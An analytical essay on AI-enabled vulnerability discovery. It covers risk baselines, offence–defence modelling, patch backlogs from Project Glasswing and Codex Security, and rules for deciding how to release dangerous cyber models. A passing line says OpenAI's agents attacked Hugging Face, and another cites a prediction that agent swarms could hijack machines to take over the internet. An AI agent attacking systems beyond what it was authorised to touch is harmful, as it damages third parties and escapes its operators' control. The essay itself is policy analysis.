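The obvious remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Measured against the original $20 million, the added harm by the tenth release in the series above is $104 million, which is hard to overlook. The paper found that developers were inconsistent about specifying which baseline they used, and recommends that they state it clearly.

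A fixed baseline shows how harm has risen, but it is a poor guide to what any one developer should do about it. In the hospital example, it would attribute $37.6 million of harm to a model, even though withholding that model would save only $9.75 million. Blocking the model on those grounds would penalise its developer for harm that the free rival had already made possible. The baseline also becomes less reliable over time, because ransom payments, criminals' methods and hospitals' defences change for reasons unrelated to AI. After some years, an estimate of harm in a world without AI becomes largely guesswork.

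A cap on total risk avoids part of this problem. If the cap in the example were $60 million, the new model would pass at $57.6 million. A later model that raised the risk by another 20%, to $69.1 million, would fail even if the increase looked modest compared with the previous release. *CENTRY* (2026) formalizes a related idea. It defines AI risk as expected harm over a set period and proposes a "risk budget" that limits how much each component of an AI system may contribute.

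A cap on an industry is harder to apply than a budget for one system, because no company controls the total. If the free rival had pushed harm to $65 million by itself, every later developer would be over the cap before releasing anything, and none could get back under it by withholding its own model. Some body would have to see all the companies' estimates, decide who may use what remains under the cap, and act against models that exceeded their share. Without such a body, whoever released first would use up what remained, which would encourage developers to rush.

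The cap would also need more accurate estimates than anyone has. When two groups of estimators can differ tenfold, a regulator cannot tell whether the total is $48 million or $58 million, and so could not reliably detect when a single release pushed the total over the cap. The regulator could detect a rise to many times the original level, though perhaps late. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that older industries became safer by learning from accidents, while AI capabilities may advance before adequate safeguards exist. That is a reason to set the cap well below the level of harm society would refuse to accept.

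In the meantime, developers could compare a new model with both the best available alternative and what attackers had at a fixed date. This would take little extra work, since both comparisons use the same estimate of harm with the new model. The fixed-date comparison should count for more with open-weight models, because developers cannot recall released copies if they find that total risk has risen too far.

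## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

SaferAI's estimates of cyber risk left out what defenders might do with the same AI models. This is a large omission for a model that finds vulnerabilities, because a gang that attacks hospitals can't use a flaw to get in if the software's maintainer fixes it and the hospitals install the patch in time.

The offence–defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Military theorists first used the idea to ask how easily one state could take another's territory, and often expressed it as a ratio of spending. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this ratio may change as both sides spend more, so an attacker who spends $6 million won't necessarily beat a defender who spends $2 million.

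Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that more spending on both sides can help attackers while there are gaps to exploit, and help defenders once they have covered nearly everything. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Their simplest example is a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border does little good, because attackers can go around it. Doubling its length closes the gap and makes it far more than twice as effective. They argue that the search for zero-days follows the same pattern.

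### A pool of 1,000 flaws

Suppose the hospitals' software contains 1,000 undiscovered flaws, all equally useful to an attacker. Attackers find a share *a* of them. Defenders search independently, and find and fix a share *d*. Attackers can use the flaws that they found and the defenders missed:

exposed flaws = 1,000 × a × (1 − d)

If each side finds 10% of 1,000 flaws, attackers find 100 and defenders have fixed ten of those, which leaves 90 exposed. If each finds 50%, 250 stay exposed. At 90%, attackers find 900, but defenders have fixed 810 of them, so only 90 stay exposed. The more flaws each side finds, the more their findings overlap, which helps defenders because a flaw they have fixed is no longer a zero-day.

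A gang needs only one exposed flaw, so ninety are still more than enough. But thorough defenders make each usable zero-day much harder to find. Attackers must find an average of about 1.1 flaws to get one if defenders have fixed 10% of the pool, and ten if defenders have fixed 90%. The result also depends on both sides finding similar shares of the flaws. If attackers find 50% and defenders find 90%, only 50 flaws stay exposed, and if the shares are reversed, 450 do.

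Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that attackers and defenders search for flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. They examined reasonable changes to these assumptions and found that the basic pattern still held.

In their model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as a defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to write a patch, and the hospitals have to install it. Suppose maintainers fix 80% of the flaws that defenders find, and users install 75% of the patches. Then patches protect users from only 60% of the flaws that defenders find, and the formula becomes 1,000 × a × (1 − 0.6d). When each side finds 90% of the flaws, 414 stay exposed instead of 90.

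The late advantage to defenders almost disappears. Exposure peaks at 417 flaws when each side finds 83% of the pool, and falls only to 400 when each finds all of it. If no more than half of the defenders' findings reach users as patches, every improvement that both sides share leaves more flaws for attackers to use.

Attackers can also learn from patches by comparing the repaired program with the old one. In the worst case, they would learn of every flaw that defenders find. They could then exploit any flaw whose patch has not reached users, including flaws they would otherwise have missed.

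| Share of flaws each side finds | Exposed if every fix reaches users | Exposed if 60% of fixes reach users | Exposed if 60% reach users and attackers learn of all defenders' findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 94 | 130 |
| 50% | 250 | 350 | 450 |
| 90% | 90 | 414 | 450 |

In the top row, attackers would have had only the 100 flaws they found themselves if defenders had never searched. The defenders' searching raised that number to 130. In the bottom row, it cut the number from 900 to 450. On these assumptions, defenders' searching reduces exposure only if the share of flaws that attackers would find anyway and the share of fixes that reach users add up to more than 100%. If 60% of fixes reach users, attackers would have to be finding more than 40% of the flaws for defenders' searching to reduce exposure.

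Defenders do better than this in practice, because they first report flaws privately and few attackers study every patch. Still, searching for flaws in good faith can make users less safe.

### Whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway

Long before AI could find flaws, the computer security specialist Eric Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) that there is no reason to expect intrusions through a flaw that a well-meaning researcher finds and keeps quiet about. Attackers must first find the flaw themselves or learn of it from a disclosure. If they were unlikely to find it, repairing it prevents few intrusions, and disclosing it may do harm.

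Thor Lancelot Simon replied on the same mailing list that, in his long experience, people who look for bugs tend to find the same ones. Rescorla answered that the rate of rediscovery was an open question that nobody had studied enough.

Their disagreement depends partly on what share of the flaw pool attackers find. If attackers find 10% of the flaws, defenders have to fix ten, on average, to remove one that attackers have found. If attackers find 90%, nine of every ten fixes remove such a flaw. Rescorla's doubt is therefore strong when attackers find few flaws, and weakens as AI models help them find more.

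The best-known data on rediscovery comes from a 2017 RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, who examined a private collection of zero-day exploits covering 14 years. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance that someone else would independently discover one of the flaws was less than 1% in the first 90 days and 5.7% within a year. Over the life of the collection, 40% became public. Exploits remained usable for an average of 6.9 years.

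Herr and Ablon (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, warn that the rate depends heavily on the period examined, so supporters of keeping zero-days secret can cite the 1% and critics the 40%. At a steady 5.7% a year, about a third of the flaws would come to light within seven years.

These numbers support Rescorla's view, though the collection is small and perhaps unusual. They may also be too low. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected that RAND could count a rediscovery only if it became public (The Intercept, 2017). A flaw in both this collection and another government's secret stockpile would not count as rediscovered, but such overlap is what worries people who want governments to disclose the flaws they find.

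AI could increase the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools may find more of the same flaws than people do, because people search less systematically. Suppose each side finds half of a pool of 1,000 flaws, and the share of attackers' finds that defenders also find rises from 50% to 80%. If every fix reaches users, the number of exposed flaws falls from 250 to 100. If 60% of fixes reach users, it falls from 350 to 260.

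The developers' own searches provide a little evidence that related models keep finding the same flaws. In November 2026, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explained that some of its totals had fallen because many of the flaws Anthropic had reported were duplicates of its other findings. This doesn't show that a gang with a different model would find the same flaws.

### What Project Glasswing and Codex Security have fixed

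In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its Mythos Preview model so that they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were serious.

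Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself. The table's earlier figures are from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, in which Coopersmith (2026) copied the company's public count in May. The later figures are from the November version of that count (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
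| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

By May, maintainers had patched 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported, and by November they had patched 12%. But the number of reported flaws not known to be patched roughly tripled over that period, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in those months, a little over five, and at that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

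The 12% figure may somewhat understate how many flaws get patched, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers publish without an announcement, and maintainers have had little time to act on the most recent reports. On the other hand, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, whether or not anyone installs it. The share could rise a good deal, but it would have to more than quadruple to pass 50%, the point at which, in the flaw pool, further discovery by both sides can begin to favour defenders.

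The quality of the findings is also in dispute. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if somebody had already reported it or maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of the programme's effect, though a slow one.

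About five months into Glasswing, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of findings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws on its dashboard, but the ledger showed 202. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had received five findings from Mythos, of which three were false, one was a harmless bug, and one was a vulnerability.

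Garrity also doubted the claimed rate of true findings, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic says an entry can be withdrawn when an edit to its details produces a new one. The difference in severity ratings is harder to dismiss. It suggests that people who know the code would agree with Claude on only about half of the flaws it rates as serious.

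In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" and complained that Anthropic asked people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later check that the details it releases match what it recorded at the time. That should eventually settle whether particular findings were genuine, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to judge the programme now.

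OpenAI's equivalent is Codex Security, an agent that looks for flaws in a customer's code, tests whether they are real and proposes patches. In 30 days of private testing, it scanned more than 1.2 million commits (saved changes to code) and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security* (2026). OpenAI says the agent had helped fix more than 3,000 critical vulnerabilities by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security CLI to help developers find and fix vulnerabilities*.

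The gap between OpenAI's 3,000 and Anthropic's 629 is little evidence of how their models compare, because OpenAI's customers are mostly repairing their own code. When Anthropic's customers did the same with a product called Claude Security, they patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, using Claude Opus 4.7 rather than the stronger Mythos. Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to the fact that a company can change its own code at once, while an open-source fix usually waits for a volunteer. All these figures come from the companies selling the products, and none measures how many attacks the patches prevented.

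A test that scores attack and repair on the same flaws allows a fairer comparison. BountyBench, which SaferAI used in its risk estimates, can do this with real vulnerabilities. If a new model were much better than earlier ones at exploiting those flaws but only slightly better at patching them, its developer would have an early warning that attackers might gain more. But such a test ends when the agent produces a working patch, so it can't measure how long a maintainer takes to accept the patch or a hospital takes to install it.

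Finding flaws is only one way to defend a network. UK AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC on three uses of AI: strengthening systems in advance, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. It gives no measured results, but detection and response could protect the hospitals from an attack that uses a stolen password or an unpatched flaw. The flaw pool doesn't include those benefits. A model that detected the gang inside the network might help the hospitals more than another hundred patches would.

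### Ninety days to write a patch

Most researchers who find a flaw in somebody else's software follow coordinated disclosure. They tell the maintainer privately and publish the flaw after a set deadline. Secrecy protects users while the maintainer fixes it, and the deadline discourages the maintainer from ignoring the problem.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out fairly typical terms. The maintainer normally has 90 days to patch a flaw, and can have 14 more if a fix is on the way. If attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw, the target is seven days. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 45 days before publishing full technical details, so that users can install it. If Anthropic reported a flaw in the hospitals' software on 1 January and the maintainer released a patch on 1 April, the hospitals would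 have until the middle of May to install it before the details came out.

Publishing reported flaws after 90 days works well when flaws are hard to find. Suppose a volunteer can repair two serious flaws a month and receives reports of 30 in one day. After 90 days, six have patches and the other 24 are due to be published without one. A model that is better at finding flaws would increase that number.

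Anthropic therefore tries to agree on a pace with maintainers before it sends them large numbers of reports. This protects the maintainers but leaves known flaws unreported for longer. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious vulnerabilities that it had not yet disclosed. The longer a flaw goes unreported, the more likely it is that somebody else, possibly an attacker, will find it. Garrity counted 18 flaws that others had found and maintainers had patched by the time Anthropic reported them.

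Maintainers also have to work out which reports are true. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws had gone to them directly, without an outside firm checking them first. In some cases the maintainers had asked for this. They have to divide their attention between Anthropic's reports and the many poor ones that other people generate with AI, and a volunteer may need an hour to find out that a plausible report is wrong.

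In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. That average probably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, which would leave out the slowest cases. Even so, the figure suggests that writing a patch takes much less time than waiting for someone to start on it.

OpenAI has tried to supply some of the missing labour. Its *Patch the Planet* (2026) concedes that "discovery alone does not protect users". In this programme, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits review the model's findings before maintainers see them, and help write the fixes. In the first week they found hundreds of bugs, filed 51 issues and submitted 64 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The work is useful, but the firm had to clear the schedules of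 dozens of engineers, which shows how much skilled human time each fix still takes. Anthropic likewise plans to shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them and deploying the patches.

### The "defender's window"

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues in *The Defender's Window* that defenders have a temporary advantage and should hurry to use it. He wrote the piece after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He points out that OpenAI released its strongest cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, while open-weight models were a few months behind. In his view, attackers will soon be able to find old flaws in many systems, but until then organisations can use better models to find and repair them.

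The advantage is real if the restrictions hold, and AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind roughly indicates how long it lasts. It is much less certain that defenders can do enough in that time. In the earlier pool of 1,000 flaws, with 60% of fixes reaching users, 70 flaws are exposed if defenders find half of them while attackers still find 10%. The number exposed rises to 350 once attackers also find half.

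What the defenders do in the meantime decides how bad that later figure is:

- If they raise the share they find from 50% to 90%, 230 flaws are exposed when attackers catch up.
- If they instead get 90% of fixes to users, 275 are exposed.
- If they manage both, 95 are exposed.

If a flaw takes the full 90 days to patch and is published the usual 45 days later, about four and a half months have passed. That is most of the window before attackers have comparable models, not counting the time the flaw waited for review. The Glasswing backlog suggests that open-source maintainers can't repair even the known flaws within that window.

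Brockman's argument is more convincing for weaknesses that an organisation can fix by itself. He asked a public OpenAI model to examine his personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 issues, such as settings that let anyone forge email from his address, and it fixed them over the next hour without needing an outside maintainer. Many of the attacks that the NCSC saw in late 2026 exploited ordinary weaknesses like these. But a mistaken fix could do more harm on a hospital's live network than on a personal website.

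Some security professionals think that AI developers exaggerate the danger. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes several who believe that organisations can manage most of it with established controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could build a network of hijacked machines capable of taking over the internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because it didn't explain how the machines would be exploited, how the network would survive or how it would escape the police.

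That is a good reply to predictions of collapse but a weaker one to Brockman's claim that hospitals and other organizations that patch late should act now, because the controls Martin's side recommends work only for those that have adopted them.

RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary for the British defence institute, describes the same months mainly as a period of danger. People had similar fears when Metasploit and other easy hacking tools spread in the 2000s. Attackers used the tools, but defenders also adopted them to test their own systems, and they became standard for both. The commentary predicts that this will happen again, with some organisations exposed before they adapt. The comparison is reassuring about the long run, but Metasploit could not find thousands of new vulnerabilities, so the transition may be rougher this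 time.

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) surveyed research and reported attacks, and similarly concluded that AI would probably help attackers more in the short term and that defenders might gain the advantage later if they coordinated. They observed that defenders were hardly using AI to sort and repair vulnerabilities. Defenders have since begun to do so on a large scale, so the survey is dated, but open-source projects patch vulnerabilities slowly, which still supports its short-term forecast.

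Schneier denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. If he is right, attackers may already have the capabilities they need, and restricting one model gives defenders little time. AISI's tests show Mythos well ahead of earlier models at attacking simulated networks, but that is a different skill from finding flaws in source code. Most public comparisons of how well models find such flaws come from Anthropic and its partners.

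The long run also depends on how many new flaws programmers add. If they introduce 300 a year and defenders fix 300, the total never falls. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the balance would clearly favour defenders only if they could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared. Brockman says OpenAI has begun training models to write more secure code, and hopes they can prove mathematically that a program meets its security requirements. Both would help with new software but do little for the hospitals' oldest equipment, whose makers may have stopped issuing patches years ago. The hospitals would have to use the window to replace those machines or disconnect them from the network.

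## Rules for weighing defensive benefit against misuse

After a developer estimates how much a new model would help hospitals and software maintainers fix security flaws, and how much it would help the gangs that attack them, the developer must still decide whether to release the model and to whom. Two developers with the same estimates can decide differently because they may disagree about how much risk a given benefit justifies.

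### One model, four ways to release it

The developer could hold the model back, offer it only to vetted defenders, release it to the public with safeguards, or publish its weights. The hypothetical figures below show what each option adds in a year compared with holding the model back. The expected misuse loss includes losses from severe events, defined as attacks that cause $2 billion of damage.

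| Option | Defensive benefit | Expected misuse loss | Net benefit | Chance of a severe event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | $0m | $0m | $0m | 0 |
| Vetted access | $60m | $10m | $50m | 0.1% |
| Public release with safeguards | $100m | $35m | $65m | 0.5% |
| Open weights | $120m | $90m | $30m | 3% |

Under a net-benefit rule, the developer chooses the option with the highest expected benefit minus expected loss, which here is public release with safeguards, at $65 million. Using this rule means accepting that one person's gain can make up for another's loss, and that a rare disaster matters only in proportion to its probability. A 0.5% chance of losing $2 billion therefore counts the same as a certain loss of $10 million.

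A ceiling rules out any option that carries more than a set chance of severe harm. With a ceiling of 0.2%, the developer can't release the model to the public or publish its weights. It can still choose between vetted access and holding back, and vetted access has the greater net benefit. Supporters of a ceiling argue that some harms are so grave that ordinary benefits can't justify a substantial chance of them. The ceiling would forbid public release even if the benefit rose from $100 million to $1 billion. Supporters intend this result, but it is also the best reason to doubt the rule.

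British safety law instead requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Koessler and colleagues trace the principle to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Typically, the operator may stop only when the cost of reducing the risk further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

To apply ALARP to the example, start with open weights and restrict the model one step at a time:

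- Moving to public release with safeguards gives up $20 million of benefit and avoids $55 million of loss.
- Moving on to vetted access gives up $40 million to avoid $25 million, or $1.60 for each dollar of loss avoided.
- Holding the model back gives up another $60 million to avoid $10 million, or $6 for each dollar.

If anything above $3 is grossly disproportionate, the developer must restrict the model to vetted access but need not go further. With a limit of $1, it could release the model publicly, as under the net-benefit rule, and with a limit of $10 it would have to withhold the model. Critics call ALARP vague, and the outcome in this example does depend on what counts as "grossly disproportionate". They also argue that ALARP makes people harmfully risk-averse and stifles innovation.

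Many industries apply ALARP only between two thresholds. They treat risks above the upper threshold as unacceptable, however great the burden of reducing them, and require no further reduction of risks below the lower one. If the upper threshold were a 1% chance of a severe event, the developer could not publish the weights, but it could still argue about whether moving from public release to vetted access would be too great a burden.

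### Where a ceiling comes from

The 0.2% in the example is arbitrary. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators usually choose a limit in one of three ways. Some look at the risks people already accept, such as the risk of driving, and a few carry out a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Most seem to copy a limit from another industry or country.

A developer that copies its risk limit from another industry can vary that limit by a factor of up to 100,000, depending on which industry it chooses. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries.

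Maritime regulators have used a form of cost-benefit analysis borrowed from aviation. It takes the ratio of social benefit, measured by company revenue, to deaths. Revenue would be a poor measure of what defenders gain from an AI model, because the model's developer earns nothing when a volunteer uses a free account to repair a program that thousands of hospitals run.

A developer setting a ceiling also has to specify how much damage counts as severe, and the thresholds in OpenAI's own documents differ by a factor of more than 100. Suppose a severe event in the example caused $100 billion of damage instead of $2 billion, with the same probabilities and other losses. Vetted access would then have an expected loss of $108 million against a benefit of $60 million, so under the net-benefit rule, the developer would hold the model back. The net-benefit rule can therefore be much stricter than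 a ceiling if the possible disaster is large enough.

One solution is to lower the maximum acceptable probability of an attack as the damage grows. The Dutch nuclear industry requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times less likely. If a developer accepted a 0.2% chance of a $2 billion attack, the same rule would allow only a 0.002% chance of a $20 billion one.

If the limit is set before the estimates are made, assessors may be tempted to produce an estimate just below it. Koessler and colleagues suggest having each assessor estimate only one step. For the hospital attack, one person might estimate the gang's chance of getting past the model's safeguards, and another its chance of entering the network. It would then be harder for either of them to push the overall estimate below the limit.

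Koessler and colleagues would use a risk limit mainly to help set capability thresholds. Because risk estimates are still unreliable, they would treat the limit as only one of several considerations in a release decision. Crossing it might, for instance, require the company to notify its board or a regulator. This is sensible for now, but a company can more easily override a limit that only informs its decision.

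Companies can also rewrite a limit after publishing it. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares successive versions of developers' frameworks, describes one framework that had promised not to release a "high" risk model externally. The later version allows deployment if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The change is defensible if the safeguards work, but it replaces a ban with the company's judgement about its own product.

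### When the probabilities are poorly known

SaferAI's human and simulated experts could differ more than tenfold over how much risk AI adds, and the risk from severe attacks is harder to estimate because so few have occurred. The table below shows the net benefit of each way of releasing the model if the true chance of a severe event differs from the estimate.

| Net benefit if the true chance is... | One tenth of the estimate | As estimated | Three times the estimate | Ten times the estimate |
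|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | $52m | $50m | $46m | $32m |
| Public release with safeguards | $74m | $65m | $45m | –$25m |
| Open weights | $84m | $30m | –$90m | –$510m |

Each option is the best one somewhere in the table, so a developer can use the net-benefit rule to choose between them only if it trusts its estimate to within a factor of about three. At worst, vetted access falls $32 million short of the best option, public release $57 million short, and open weights more than $500 million short.

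Robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risk, works in roughly this way. It compares options across many possible futures and favours those that do tolerably well in most of them. Ziosi and colleagues note that such methods are largely untested for frontier AI. A developer that used one and chose vetted access would also give up $15 million a year if its original estimate was right.

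A ceiling is just as sensitive to bad estimates. If the true chances are three times as high as estimated, vetted access carries a 0.3% chance of a severe event and exceeds the 0.2% limit. The usual remedy is a margin of safety, which Koessler and colleagues think should be larger when the harm is more severe and harder to reverse. According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI companies' frameworks often lack one. But a margin that allowed for a tenfold error would reduce the working limit to 0.02%. The developer would have to withhold the model, and hospitals would go without its help because the estimates were poor, even if the model was fairly safe.

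The developer can also choose a form of access that it can change later if it made a mistake. It can widen vetted access or narrow public access, though it can't undo the attacks that happened in the meantime. It can't recall published weights, so a single year's figures understate the stakes of releasing them.

Suppose there is a one in four chance that severe events are ten times as likely as the developer estimated, and that otherwise the estimate is right. Public release would then bring an expected $42.5 million over a year, and vetted access $45.5 million. If six months of vetted access showed whether the estimate was right, the developer could start with vetted access and then choose the better option, which would bring an expected $51.1 million.

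This calculation favours starting small, but it assumes that vetted access would reveal the danger. Vetted access might show how capable the model is and how much defenders gain. It would show much less about misuse, because vetting is supposed to keep out the people most likely to misuse the model.

### Who gains and who bears the loss

The net-benefit rule adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a positive total can hide a loss to one group. Suppose public release brings hospitals only $20 million of the $100 million benefit, because few of them have staff who can use the model well, but $30 million of the $35 million loss. Hospitals are then $10 million worse off, while everyone else is $75 million better off. If vetted access instead brings hospitals $15 million of the benefit and $8 million of the loss, they are $7 million better off.

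The rule still favours public release because the total benefit is higher. The banks, software companies and others that gain could pay the hospitals $17 million, which would leave the hospitals as well off as under vetted access and everyone else still better off. But the rule doesn't require them to pay, and a patient whose operation is cancelled can't easily get compensation from a company that used the model to fix its website.

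The developer also gains, because it receives the subscription fees, while most of the damage falls on people who never bought its product. Koessler and colleagues therefore think that regulators have better incentives and more legitimacy than companies when deciding how much risk is acceptable.

Other industries sometimes protect vulnerable groups with separate limits. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk thresholds for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. A cyber framework could similarly limit the chance of a severe attack on hospitals, no matter how much other organisations would benefit. The developer would then need to estimate the risk to hospitals separately, which is difficult but directs attention to organisations that are slow to install security patches.

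A simple ceiling arguably gives defensive benefits too little weight. The 0.5% in the example includes only severe events that attackers cause with the model, not those that defenders prevent. If public release also prevented severe attacks that would otherwise have had a 0.4% chance of happening, the overall chance of a severe event would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, and public release would pass.

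Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept a new risk if it achieves an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. The principle suits cybersecurity better than many fields because harm and benefit can both be expressed as attacks, either caused or prevented. It is also easy to abuse, because nobody observes the attacks that a model prevents, and a company eager to release its model could claim as many as it needed. The organisations that benefit may also not be the ones that bear the new risk, for example if banks become safer while hospitals face more attacks. A developer that wants credit for prevented attacks should therefore have to show which organisations would be safer and how it knows.

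### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The American government already has a procedure for a narrower version of this choice, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). When a federal agency discovers a zero-day, the government uses the VEP to decide whether to tell the software's maker so the flaw can be fixed, or keep it secret and use it for espionage or law enforcement. "Equities" here means the competing interests at stake.

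Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, argued that the government needed to keep some flaws for use against very capable adversaries who might otherwise go undetected. He thought the government had a vital responsibility to weigh that value against the risk.

The process was largely secret until November 2017. According to National Law Review's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* (2017), the government published the rules after criticism over allegations that significant attacks had exploited software flaws it had kept secret. WannaCry, for example, spread using an exploit that the National Security Agency (NSA) is widely believed to have developed.

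The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosing a security flaw the default unless there is a demonstrable, overriding interest in using it. On the review board, the NSA and CIA may want to use a flaw, while the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security have more reason to want it fixed.

They consider how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage exploiting it could do, and whether the maker will produce a patch that users install. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence or police work, taking into account whether the agency could get the same result another way. They also consider relations with companies and allied countries. The presumption settles close cases, which an instruction to weigh costs and benefits would leave open.

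Public Knowledge, a campaign group, welcomed the decision to make disclosure the default. Other observers question how much the process constrains the agencies. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* points out that loopholes let the government keep some flaws out of the review. The NSA, one of the agencies with the most to gain from secrecy, also runs the board's secretariat.

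The first public figures are in ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies. The appendix reports that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 fiscal year. It doesn't give the number withheld, which the government reports only to congressional intelligence committees, so the public can't tell how often the presumption of disclosure prevails. The office also didn't know how many of the 39 had been patched.

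Ten of the 39 flaws disclosed that year were ones the board had considered in earlier years and then reconsidered. Those disclosures depended on the board's willingness to revisit its decisions, which is a good reason to set a review date for any decision to withhold a model.

Releasing an AI model differs from disclosing a security flaw in several ways. An agency can disclose a flaw to only the company able to fix it, whereas a public release gives a model to attackers and defenders at the same time. The presumption of disclosure therefore supports sharing a model with maintainers more strongly than releasing it to everyone. The agency also knows what the flaw is and which product it affects, and a patch can end the danger. A developer releasing a model doesn't know which flaws people will find with it, and they can keep using it to find new ones.

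Anthropic alone had reported more than 5,000 flaws in open-source software by November 2026, far too many for a committee used to a few dozen disclosures a year. A developer can't review every flaw its model might find individually, so it has to judge the capability as a whole.

An AI company also has nobody in the position of the Commerce Department. Its safety staff may argue for caution, but they work for the company that wants to sell the model, and no one involved in the decision represents the hospitals. A developer could borrow this part of the process by letting outside defenders and likely victims see the evidence and record their objections before a release. They would need enough access to challenge the estimates, and companies may be reluctant to give it for commercial or security reasons.

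### When a rival releases first

Some frameworks, including OpenAI's, let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without equivalent protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a similar clause from Anthropic's 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten. Anthropic said it might lower the safeguards it required in such a case because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

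The argument for these clauses is that strict safeguards mostly hinder honest users if attackers can use a rival's less protected model instead. A company with strict safeguards might also lose customers to that rival, and more people would then use the less protected model.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning to open models. It would require the most intensive testing and an outside audit for an open-weight model that surpassed the best closed ones, standard tests for one that matched them, and lighter measures for one well below them. This directs effort towards new capabilities, but it doesn't account for how much help attackers can get from each model. An open model six months behind the frontier may still be the best hacking tool a gang can use without safeguards, because the stronger closed models refuse the gang's requests, and light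 testing would miss that risk.

A developer that cites a rival's model to justify a release also has to count how that model changes both the benefit and the loss from the release. Suppose the developer's public release would, on its own, bring defenders $100 million of benefit and cause $35 million of loss, but a rival's public model already provides $80 million of that benefit and causes $30 million of that loss. The release then adds $20 million of benefit and $5 million of loss, for a net gain of $15 million. If the developer subtracted the existing loss but not the existing benefit, it would claim a net gain of $95 million.

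The main objection is that several companies reasoning this way can create a collective action problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes such a problem, in which every company invests less in safety than it would like and they all keep roughly the same position in the race. Koessler and colleagues warn that the problem worsens if companies count models they merely expect rivals to release. Each could then behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

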